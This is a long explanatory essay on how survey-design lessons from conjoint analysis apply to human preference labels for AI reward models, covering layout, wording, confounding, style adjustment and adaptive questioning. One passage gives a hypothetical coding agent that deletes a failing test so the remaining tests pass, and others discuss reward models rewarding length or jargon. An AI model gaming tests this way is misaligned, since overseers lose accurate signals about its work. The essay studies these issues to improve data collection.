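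Attention may also contribute. Suppose a survey shows every combination of four prices and two batteries once. Each price appears twice and each battery four times, so the prices stay more novel and may attract more attention. De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments*, tested this idea in three experiments that asked people how much they would pay for products. The effect appeared when one attribute had more levels than the other. When both had equally many levels, it appeared only if one attribute's levels were made relatively more novel. Even an attribute with fewer levels showed the effect when its levels were the more novel ones. This is good evidence that novelty can change an attribute's weight, but the explanation based on evenly spaced answers could also be true.

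Orme and Hewett, who work for the survey-software company Sawtooth Software, checked whether the problem affects choice-based conjoint. Respondents chose among three televisions or three electric cars, with an option to buy none. The researchers kept the range fixed at $500 to $1,000 for the televisions' price and 150 to 450 miles for the cars' driving range, and gave each respondent one of five versions:

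| Number of levels | Importance of price (televisions) | Importance of driving range (cars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 43% | 57% |
| 21 | 38% | 56% |

Importance rose in both studies, but by far less than in the refrigerator study. The television results are noisy, with little more than 100 people per version, and the only significant difference was between three levels and 11. If much of the effect comes from people spacing their answers evenly, it should be weaker here, because someone who just picks a television has no rating scale to spread answers over.

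Orme and Hewett advise using at least four levels for attributes such as price, though in closing they recommend three or more. They tell analysts not to worry too much about the rest. In a textbook passage they quote, Orme and Keith Chrzan suggest matching the variety shoppers see, because a shelf with many brands may draw attention to brand in real life too. If De Wilde and colleagues are right, giving every attribute the same number of levels should also help, but that could make the survey less like a shop.

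### Which attribute comes first

Eye-tracking shows that people tend to read choice tables from top to bottom and left to right, so we might expect the top attribute to get extra weight. Researchers call this primacy, and they call extra weight on the last attribute recency, as *Order in multi‐attribute product choice decisions* explains.

The evidence that attribute order changes average weights is fairly weak. *Order of Presentation of Dimensions Does Not Systematically Bias Utility Weights* found no consistent bias in a survey on quality of life with cancer, though it describes earlier findings as conflicting. In Britain and Australia, *Valuing health and wellbeing using discrete choice experiment* compared a survey version that listed health attributes first with one that listed wellbeing attributes first. Four of 78 estimates differed significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance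 alone would produce.

The order did seem to affect how sensible the answers were. Some worse levels of an attribute came out as better than milder ones. The wellbeing-first version had three of these reversals in Britain and five in Australia, while the health-first version had one in each country. These numbers are small, but they suggest some orders are harder to follow than others.

An average can also hide the fact that some people ignore an attribute. In *Does attribute order influence attribute-information processing in discrete choice experiments?*, Logar, Brouwer and Campbell (2020) found no significant effect of order with a standard model, which assumes that everyone considers every attribute. When they allowed for people ignoring some attributes, both the values of the moved attributes and the share of people who ignored them differed between the two orders. A designer can balance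 out such effects by randomising the order between people, while keeping it fixed for each person so that nobody has to search for the price in every new table.

### When a third option changes the choice between two

People's choice between two phones can also depend on what else is for sale. Suppose they split evenly between a standard phone at $500 and one with the better battery at $660. The company adds another phone with the better battery, identical except that it costs $720. Hardly anyone should want it, but it makes the $660 phone look like a bargain. This is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982. The last row of the table uses invented shares to illustrate it:

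| | Standard, $500 | Better battery, $660 | Better battery, $720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phones on sale | 50% | 50% | |
| Three phones, logit forecast | 36.5% | 36.5% | 27% |
| Three phones, attraction effect | 42% | 56% | 2% |

The compromise effect favours the option in the middle. If the company adds a luxury phone at $1,100 instead, some people will switch from the $500 phone to the $660 one because it now seems like a moderate choice. In the experiments described earlier, middle options lost much of this advantage when people could decline to choose.

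Both effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the proportional pattern that the logit model assumes. The attraction effect is a deeper problem because it increases the $660 phone's share. In any random utility model where utilities don't depend on the menu, adding a third phone can't do this, because anyone who picks the $660 phone from three would also have picked it from two. More flexible models of the errors can solve the red bus problem, but they can't explain this increase.

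A comparison of two AI responses contains no third option, so neither effect can arise within it. But some developers collect annotators' rankings of several responses and split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses yields six pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, with four to nine responses at a time.

Suppose annotators split evenly between a worked solution to a math problem and a short explanation when they see only those two, but the list they rank also contains a clumsier version of the worked solution. If the clumsier version has the same effect as the $720 phone, about 57% of annotators will put the good worked solution above the short explanation. The developer stores that result as an ordinary pair, with no record of the clumsier version, and the reward model learns a lead of about 0.29 for the good worked solution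 that wouldn't exist in a direct comparison. Fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking doesn't fix this, because that model makes the same independence assumption.

Clumsy versions probably resemble some kinds of answer more often than others, which would keep the errors from cancelling out. Developers often sample the responses from one model, and the kind of answer it writes most often will tend to have the most inferior copies on the list. Annotators could then favour whatever the model already does. This is a guess, but developers could easily test it by showing some annotators a pair alone and others the same pair with a third response. Detecting a change from 50% to 57% would take about 800 independent labels in each group.

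### One labelling task in five versions

The most direct evidence that task design affects AI data comes from the tweet experiment mentioned earlier. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 Americans to five versions of a labelling task that differed only in how the questions were arranged. Each group read the same definitions and labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people in the group labelling each tweet.

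| Arrangement of the questions | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

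Annotators applied a label more often when its question came first, except for offensive language with two screens per tweet, where the order made almost no difference. Kern and colleagues suspect that tiredness lowered the quality of the second batch of offensive-language labels, though they did not see the same pattern for hate speech.

They then trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each version. Tested against labels from all five versions combined, the models were 77.2% to 80.2% accurate for offensive language and 68.1% to 70.4% accurate for hate speech. Each figure is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. These differences are modest, but the models' predictions for individual tweets differed more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on offensive language was 0.86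 to 0.90 among the four models trained on separate-screen labels, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between those models and the one-screen model.

It isn't clear that models trained on different versions learned different standards for what is offensive. If they had, each model should have been best at predicting labels from its own version, and that didn't happen. The one-screen labels for offensive language may be noisier, since the models predicted them with below-average accuracy. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the models were most accurate on the one-screen labels for hate speech. Running one version twice with different annotators would have shown how much labels differ when the design is the same.

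A developer also couldn't have predicted the direction of the effect. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, summarised by Kern and colleagues, splitting the questions across two screens lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive from 40.0% to about 34% or 35%, whereas here it raised the share. Layout clearly affects the labels, but the two experiments don't provide a rule for correcting labels already collected. For a new project, it is sensible to pilot two layouts on the same items and compare the answers.

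### Equivalent prompts with different wording

Annotators also respond to the wording of what they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PluriHarms harm ratings from 100 people. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning, with 281 cases in which the same person had rated both prompts in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

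The most extreme case was a pair of requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor. One person gave a score of 100 to the request to override the boron controls while "ignoring alarms" and a score of 0 to the request to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Someone who knows little about reactors might take the second request for an engineering question. The label would still be wrong, but because of limited knowledge rather than a preference that depends on wording.

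Random error could also produce the larger gaps, and without repeated prompts there is no baseline for measuring it. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of about 15 points, about 16% of pairs would differ by more than 30 points even with identical wording. But then only about half of the pairs would be within 15 points, and the actual figure is 71%. The data look more like a majority of pairs with small differences and a minority with very large ones, some of which may come from wording and others from carelessness.

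Ghafouri and colleagues also examined four pairs in which one prompt was clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of those cases, people rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. In a small follow-up survey with minor wording changes, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores. The survey wasn't a controlled experiment, so it adds only a little evidence.

All of these results come from ratings of single prompts. Wording might matter more when people compare two responses, because the two nearly always differ in wording as well as content. Suppose both responses to a question about surgery give the same correct risk, one as "95% recover fully" and the other as "5% do not". An annotator who picks the first prefers its wording, and the reward model may learn to favour reassuring language.

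Whether this counts as an error depends on who will see the wording. A user will read the response in the same words as the annotator did, and may prefer the reassuring version for the same reason. The user won't see the annotator's screen. If the annotation tool displays headings as raw symbols, hides the end of long answers or always puts the newer model on the left, any effect on the labels is a pure artifact. Market researchers have seen how much damage this can do. Mao, Kessels and Mee, in *Beyond Randomization*, show with a study of product packaging that ignoring the order of the options can bias the estimates severely. Developers can remove most such artifacts by matching the user's display and randomising the sides, whereas no change of display will remove the appeal of reassuring words. (AI judges have position habits of their own.)

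### Changing people's choices to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose the way a preference model assumes. When people don't choose that way, researchers usually change the model instead. The team taught people a driving game in which players lose one point per move, gain one for a coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. People then compared short sections of two routes.

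Suppose the goal is ten moves away. One route collects two coins in three moves but heads directly away from the goal, so its score so far is −1. The other makes three moves toward the goal and has a score of −3. A partial-return model, which assumes people add up the points so far, predicts that they will pick the coin route. But the best possible final score is 36 for the coin route and 40 for the direct one. A regret model, which assumes people judge how far the decisions fell short of the best ones, predicts that they will pick the direct route.

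The researchers tried to push people toward one model or the other:

| What they changed | People per group | Did choices move toward points so far? | Did choices move toward better decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained them on one game and tested them on another | 10 | Yes | No |
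| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the figures worked well, but a developer couldn't do it in practice because it requires knowing the values that the labels are supposed to reveal. Rewording the question is the easiest method. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while others read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes had a statistically significant effect.

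In a version of the game with random teleporting, a question meant to focus people on expected results instead moved their choices significantly toward the regret model. The tests compared individual labels, but nine or ten people supplied all the labels in each group, so the significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence.

A better fit to the preference model didn't always produce a better reward function. After people learned to add up points, their choices matched the partial-return model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical difficulty in recovering rewards from such choices. They stress that they wanted to change how people express their preferences, not what they value. They could separate the two in the game because they had told everyone what each outcome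 was worth. A developer doesn't know what outcomes are worth to real annotators, and training them might replace their own judgment with the developer's rule.

Whether annotators judge immediate results or the quality of decisions makes largely no difference when they compare single responses, as they do for most language model preference labels. It matters when they judge part of a long task. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test so that the remaining tests pass. An annotator who judges immediate results may prefer this agent to one that is still tracking down the bug, while an annotator who judges decisions should prefer the agent that is still working on the bug. Written instructions should specify which to judge, and the small effects of rewording suggest that annotators may also need worked examples.

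### The spread of quality among responses

A conjoint analyst chooses how widely each attribute varies, but in AI preference data the range depends largely on which models write the responses. Suppose 30% of an older model's responses contain a factual error and only 3% of a newer model's do. If errors occur independently, 10,000 labeled pairs from the older model will include about 4,200 in which exactly one response contains an error, while 10,000 from the newer model will include fewer than 600. Tone and layout will therefore decide many more of the newer model's labels, even if annotators care about accuracy as much as before.

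This is the arithmetic part of the range effect, and the developer would be wrong to conclude that annotators now care more about tone. Having fewer informative pairs also makes the estimated penalty for errors about 2.7 times less precise. Precision improves only slowly with more labels, so it may be better to include some pairs in which one response contains a known error, as a conjoint designer would.

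The psychological part is harder to detect. Annotators may judge responses relative to the others in the batch, as survey respondents may judge prices relative to the range shown. The same minor error could then look more serious among excellent responses than among poor ones. Graded judgments are probably the most vulnerable, as ratings are in conjoint analysis, because people who like to use the whole scale will call a response "much better" in any batch, however small the real differences. When a developer collects labels over many rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, the same grade could come to mean a smaller difference as the models improve.

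Developers could measure the effect of surrounding responses by hiding the same few hundred pairs among strong responses for one random group of annotators and among weak responses for another. If the groups disagree about how much friendliness makes up for a factual slip, the surrounding responses have changed the weight of accuracy. If they agree on that but use "much better" at different rates, only the grades have shifted, and developers can use the shared pairs to put old and new grades on a common scale.

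## What can be learned when attributes are not assigned at random

When people pick the phone with the better battery more often, a conjoint analyst can say that the battery is the reason, because the analyst decided which phones would have it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher draws each option's attributes at random from a distribution fixed in advance. If the draws are independent, phones with the better battery have the same prices and cameras, on average, as phones without it, and the same kinds of people judge both. Apart from chance, only the battery can then explain why they win more often. (It may work by suggestion, if people assume that a phone with a good battery also has a good screen.)

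Nobody assigns attributes to a language model's responses at random. A response may be long because it covers every case, and that thoroughness may also make it more accurate.

### Longer and more accurate at once

Suppose every pair in a dataset contains one accurate response and one with an error, and the accurate response is always longer. Annotators pick it 80% of the time. At least three kinds of annotator could have produced that figure:

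| What annotators want | Share choosing the longer response when it is accurate | Share choosing the longer response when it has the error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 80% | 20% |
| Length only | 80% | 80% |
| Both equally | 80% | 50% |

The dataset contains only pairs of the kind in the middle column, where all three look the same. Pairs of the kind in the last column would settle the question. If they made up 5% of 10,000 pairs, the developer would have 500, which is plenty to tell 20% from 50% or 80%.

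Paying someone to record which responses contain errors is expensive, whereas a computer can count words for free. Suppose annotators want only accuracy, the longer response is the accurate one in 90% of pairs, and they pick the longer response 74% of the time. Because of what statisticians call confounding, an analyst who knows only the lengths will conclude that being longer adds 1.05 to a response's score. That is three-quarters of the true weight of accuracy, even though the true weight of length is zero.

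The people who judge can also introduce confounding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists conditions that are sufficient for inferring the causal effects of a response's features from people's choices. Nothing can influence both which responses a person sees and which one they choose, every combination of features must have some chance of appearing, and the features must capture everything about a response that matters to the choice. Random assignment satisfies the first two conditions in a conjoint survey. Chat data can violate the first whenever users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other people do.

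### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Arena tries to recover some of the missing control with statistics. Its style control adds the differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\right)$$

Here *β* is a model's score, *Δ* is the difference between the two answers in feature *f*, and *γ* is the weight of that feature, estimated from the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. A model's score reflects the part of its results in the votes that these style features don't explain. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method on its own votes, reports that Arena's leaderboard has shown style-adjusted scores by default since May 2025.

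Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to about 137,000 votes between answers from 116 models on the French site compar:IA. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rise when its lead over its rival in a feature grows by one standard deviation. The estimates all control for which model wrote each answer.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
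|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

An 11% rise in the odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning. The weights shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together, so each feature's weight partly reflects the effects of the others until the model includes them. (The last column also uses about 7% fewer votes, which makes little difference.) Adding a measure of accuracy might shrink the weights further, but the vote data doesn't include one.

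This instability may explain why studies disagree about which feature matters most. *WorldPM* (2025) found that controlling for length affected the evaluation of preference models more than controlling for formatting did. In the French votes, bold text had a slightly larger weight than length.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Among OpenAI's models, gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Whether the new order is better depends on why people vote for formatted answers. The adjustment removes a bias if headings merely impress voters, but it penalises a model for writing a better answer if the headings help a reader find, for example, the right dose of a medicine.

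Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting the ranking for formatting slightly lowered its rank correlation with all seven capability tests they checked. If style were only a distraction, the adjustment should have raised these correlations. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure, fell from 0.72 to 0.70. The tests covered only 10 to 38 of the models, so all these changes could be due to chance, and the comparison can't show that either ranking is more accurate. The researchers recommend publishing both.

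They also recommend an experiment that varies the formatting of identical content. A site could remove the bolding from one randomly chosen answer in each pair and check whether the other answer won more than half the time. If bolding raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, about 2,900 independent votes, roughly 2% of the number in the French study, would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

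### Changing one feature at a time

Editing can also create the missing comparisons. A language model can add jargon to a response, but it may also tidy the grammar, and people might then prefer the edited version for its grammar. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by having the model add the jargon and then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the rewritten version with jargon to the one without it cancels the side effects if both rewrites have the same ones.

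Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to make pairs that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

In a sample of that training data, people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models apparently learned to favor jargon, since they often scored the version with more of it higher. On the edited pairs, their preferences differed from the human majority's more than half the time for jargon, and also for vagueness. Confounding would produce this pattern. People may have chosen the jargon-filled responses in the training data for their substance, while the reward models learned to reward the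 jargon itself.

By contrast, people seem to like lists even when the content stays the same. They chose the response with a list in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one response had one, and the reward models' preference for lists matched human choices on about 85% of the edited pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over all five features. Much of that could be noise in the human judgments. If opinion on a pair splits 60 to 40, a majority of three people will favour the less popular response 35% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would often appear wrong. Noise doesn't so easily explain why the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a positive one with a strong reward model's choices (+0.36).

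The edits also changed more than they should have. In one published example of lengthening, a sentence about exercise gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol, so the longer version contains more information. *DynaCF* (2026) guards against some such problems by discarding edits that share too few words with the original and, for structured material such as equations, edits that lose any of the numbers. Neither check would have caught the added exercise advice. Some features, such as correctness, can't be isolated at all, because correcting an error changes what the response says.

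### A slight preference for certain words

Juzek and Ward (2025) used a looser kind of control in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* to study why language models overuse words such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They gave 9,853 half-finished scientific abstracts to two versions of a small Llama model, one with both preference training and training to follow instructions, and one with neither. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other.

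To test whether people prefer such words, they had the trained version write 500 abstracts from each of 50 keyword lists. They selected 30 pairs of abstracts of nearly equal length, one with many of the favoured words and the other with few. They recruited participants from countries like those where AI companies often hire annotators, mostly in Africa. The 213 participants who passed the checks made 4,039 choices and picked the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

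Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats the choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them and all were about the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for this, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 50% is well within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people favour these words in general.

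The result for "nuanced" also fits their explanation poorly. This word had the largest increase of all, yet when the wordier abstract contained it, people picked that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the fact and suggest that people may have recognised the word as typical of AI.

They also selected abstracts rather than editing them, so two versions could differ in sentence structure or in which findings they mentioned. A larger experiment that swapped single words would be more convincing. The question matters because training can magnify a small preference. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a lead of 0.096 in reward score. That lead would multiply the probability of the wordier abstract relative to the plainer one by about 2.6, using the earlier formula for training with a drift penalty and the same penalty strength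 of 0.1.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed

Adjustment and editing both require the researcher to name a feature in advance. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for features in the data with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into parts that people can often interpret. It reports that in seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of the predictive signal that an opaque model captured.

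Some of these features would have been hard to guess. Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured them. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

A discovered feature is still only correlated with winning. In the earlier example, a discovery method could describe the winning responses as "detailed" or as "correct", and the choices would fit either description. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) gives the feature "includes educational content" the largest weight in its model of HH-RLHF. Annotators may value educational content itself, or they may value length or the absence of a refusal, both of which could accompany it.

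Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use common sense to narrow the possible explanations for a choice. They ask a language model to suggest reasons for choosing each option, then condense the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films. The preference model can use only those dimensions, which should keep it from giving weight to something irrelevant, such as a film's place in the alphabet.

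In experiments with about 450 people each, this method predicted choices better than the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. A purely statistical summary of the same size predicted choices about as well as the method for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas. Using readable names therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but the film result is no evidence that the names identify the causes of people's choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on people choosing between AI responses. In an offline analysis of such responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation, compared with about 15% to 17% in the other domains.

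Some participants could also remove conclusions about themselves they disagreed with. For films, they preferred the corrected profile, but it predicted their other choices no better than the uncorrected one. People's agreement with a description of their tastes is therefore a poor test of how well it predicts their choices.

### What people say matters to them

When people are asked directly which features they want, they tend to call everything important. Before their conversations, participants in PRISM rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100, and the averages were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factual and informative answers and 87 for good writing. Someone who rates everything about 90 hasn't said what they would give up, whereas choosing between two phones forces them to give something up. Older research on judgment also found that the weights people report only partly match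 those researchers infer from their decisions.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with the scores they later gave to responses in 7,978 conversations. In each conversation, the participant scored up to four responses to the same prompt on a 100-point scale. Comparing scores only within this set removes any differences between people or prompts that affect all of those scores equally.

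Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had no question about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. Relevance to the prompt was associated with scores 3.7 points higher, lists and headings with scores 1.9 points higher, and language typical of refusals with scores 2.1 points lower.

The researchers then tested whether people who called a quality important rewarded it more. The answer depended on how they measured the quality:

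| How the researchers measured a quality | Extra reward for it per standard deviation of stated importance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A simple feature of the text | 0.00 points | 0.09 |
| A mix of text features that predicts people's impressions | 0.33 points | 0.14 |
| Other participants' opinion of the model that wrote it | 0.85 points | 0.23 |

These are averages over seven qualities, estimated together. When the researchers tested the simple features in their planned analysis, the effect was 0.09 points, also indistinguishable from zero. The simple feature for factual answers counted numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor measure of whether an answer is true. A person could value factual answers, recognise them and still show no link on this measure. The weak link between stated and inferred importance may therefore be due as much to poor measures as to people's poor knowledge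 of their own preferences.

Concrete requests were more informative about how people weigh length. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. A one-standard-deviation increase in such requests was associated with a 0.8-point lower weight on length, about a seventh of the average weight. But knowing a person's requests improved predictions of which response they would prefer by only 0.13 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.8%, while a better model of what people in general prefer added 1.11 points.

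The study has several limits. The responses came from 21 models from late 2023, participants gave scores instead of making forced choices, and Chen and colleagues added the comparison of three measures after writing their analysis plan. Models that people considered strong in one quality also tended to rank high in the others (an average correlation of 0.92), which makes it harder to tell which quality people rewarded. Since nobody assigned length at random, the 5.6 points don't show that people want long answers. Participants also perceived the longer responses as more factual and informative, which may have been true.

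Annotators could give a reason for each choice instead of stating general priorities. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that adding reasons made reward models rely much less on features that merely accompany the preferred option. But the options in that study were sequences of actions, not texts. Also, in Wu's experiment, people often gave sensible reasons for a response they hadn't chosen.

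### Whether a reward model needs to know the reason

A developer could reply that a reward model only has to predict choices, not explain them. If accurate responses are nearly always long, length predicts choices well whether annotators want accuracy or length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models four extra measurements: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. The models' score for separating preferred from rejected responses, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. This improvement didn't depend on knowing which of the measured features people cared about.

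This defence works as long as new responses resemble the ones that people compared. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when they don't. They took AI responses scored for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated annotators who gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instructions three-quarters. The two qualities were unrelated in some training sets and nearly always went together in others. The researchers then tested the reward models on new responses in which the relationship between the qualities was either the same or reversed.

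| Correlation between the qualities in training | Accuracy when the relationship holds | Accuracy when it is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on familiar responses would see almost no difference between the first row and the last. About half of the ten-point gap in the last row appears even without any correlation in training, perhaps because the choice is closer when each response is better on one of the two qualities. The correlation accounts for the rest. The two qualities had a correlation of 0.63 in the full dataset, so the last row isn't an extreme case.

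Training can also push responses outside the range that people compared. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy, and they compared responses of 100 to 500 words, where the longer ones had fewer errors. The reward model learns to add 0.3 to the score for every extra 100 words. Training against that score then lengthens responses to 1,500 words, though they are no more accurate than at 500. The reward model predicts that people will pick a 1,500-word response over a 500-word one 95% of the time. These annotators would split evenly, and anyone who minded the extra reading would pick the shorter one. Held-out pairs from the original data can't reveal the mistake, because none contains a 1,500-word response.

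Standard benchmarks may miss it as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on edited pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was marked as the loser. The average gap between how often the models chose that version and how often people did fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0, but the models' overall scores on RewardBench barely changed.

Developers have some protection, because a penalty for drifting from the original model keeps responses closer to the range that people compared, and new rounds of labels extend that range. Once long, inaccurate responses start to appear, annotators can reject them, which supplies the comparisons missing from the first dataset. Predicting choices is therefore a reasonable goal for a reward model if the developer updates it often and optimises against it lightly, but much riskier if the model stays fixed while training optimises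 heavily against it.

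## Whether choosing questions from earlier answers biases the result

Random assignment makes it easier to tell what caused a choice, but it wastes questions. If someone has refused to pay $100 for a better battery, an analyst learns almost nothing by offering it for $200. Adaptive survey software uses earlier answers to avoid such questions, and AI developers can pick pairs of responses in much the same way. But the earlier answers contain random errors, which then influence what people see next. The resulting error in the estimates is called endogeneity bias.

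### Pairs that look equally attractive

Sawtooth Software's Adaptive Conjoint Analysis is one of the most widely used programs of this kind. It first asks respondents how much each feature matters to them, then shows them pairs of products and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other, so the answers are ratings, not forced choices. After each answer, the program updates its estimates of that person's part-worths and looks for another pair whose options have nearly equal estimated utility, a rule researchers call utility balance. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, report that the program brought in 37% of Sawtooth's sales in 2001 and still picked questions as it had on the Apple II in the late 1970s.

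Utility balance suits forced choices well. If the logit model already gives one phone a 95% chance of winning, the answer will rarely be a surprise. If the phones in each pair differ by the same amount in their features, the information in a choice is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that one phone wins. An even pair is then about five times as informative as a 95% pair. A choice between two identical phones reveals nothing, even though the pair is perfectly balanced. In the most useful pairs, the phones differ a good deal in several features, but the differences nearly cancel out.

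With ratings, close pairs have no such advantage, and perfectly balanced pairs would be harmful because every rating would be zero apart from error, so part-worths twice as large would fit just as well. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, the adaptive questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set that kept the features uncorrelated.

### How an early error inflates the estimates

Suppose a better battery is worth 2 to someone and a better camera is worth 1. The survey first asks how much they prefer the battery to the camera. The true answer is 1, but the person makes an error of +2 or −2, with equal probability, and answers 3 or −1. The survey then asks what one of the features is worth alone, and the person answers exactly. The analyst works out the other feature's value from the two answers.

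A fixed survey always asks about the camera, while an adaptive survey asks next about whichever feature looks less valuable, because phones with and without that feature seem closest in value.

| Error in the first answer | Adaptive survey | Fixed survey |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Battery 4, camera 1 | Battery 4, camera 1 |
| −2 | Battery 2, camera 3 | Battery 0, camera 1 |
| Average | Battery 3, camera 2 | Battery 2, camera 1 |

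After an error of +2, the camera looks less valuable, so both surveys ask about it and get 1. Adding that to the first answer gives 4 for the battery. After an error of −2, the battery looks less valuable, so the adaptive survey asks about the battery and gets 2, which makes the camera look worth 3. On average, the adaptive survey overstates both values by 1, which is 50% of the battery's true value and 100% of the camera's.

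The fixed survey's errors are just as large, but they go in both directions. The adaptive survey checks a feature when an error has made it look less valuable than the other, but not when an error has made it look more valuable, so only the overestimates remain. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value.

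They also simulated 1,000 people with identical tastes judging laptop bags with nine features and a price. After 20 adaptive questions per person, the attribute with a true value of 10 was estimated at 11.8, or 18% too high, while the one with a true value of 100 was estimated at 111.6, or 12% too high. This difference distorts dollar values, which are calculated by dividing by the part-worth of price. Price was one of the less important attributes, and its part-worth was also 18% too high, so the most valuable feature appeared to be worth $142 instead of $150. A company that could add the feature for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

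When Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but gave the simulated people new random errors, the bias disappeared. This is good evidence that the bias comes from the link between the errors and the questions. The bias also grew over roughly the first 20 questions before levelling off. In a real survey, that growth could look like a change in people's preferences, so adaptive surveys are poorly suited to detecting the learning and fatigue described earlier.

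In a comparison with real people, 88 respondents answered fixed questions about laptop bags and 80 answered adaptive ones. The part-worths averaged 42% higher in the adaptive group. A handle seemed to be worth about $28 in the adaptive group and $16 in the fixed group, so a company thinking of charging $20 for one would reach opposite conclusions depending on which kind of questions it used. Smaller values were expected to rise proportionally more, but this pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance.

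The winner's curse probably can't explain a gap of 42% by itself. The two groups may also have had different tastes, and people who see only close pairs may exaggerate their preferences to use the whole rating scale. Hauser and Toubia call the effects modest, about as large as the random error in people's answers, and expect them to matter only for decisions that depend on precise values. They also found no sign that difficult questions made people more careful, and the random errors were 16% larger with the adaptive questions.

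### What changes if the analyst uses every answer

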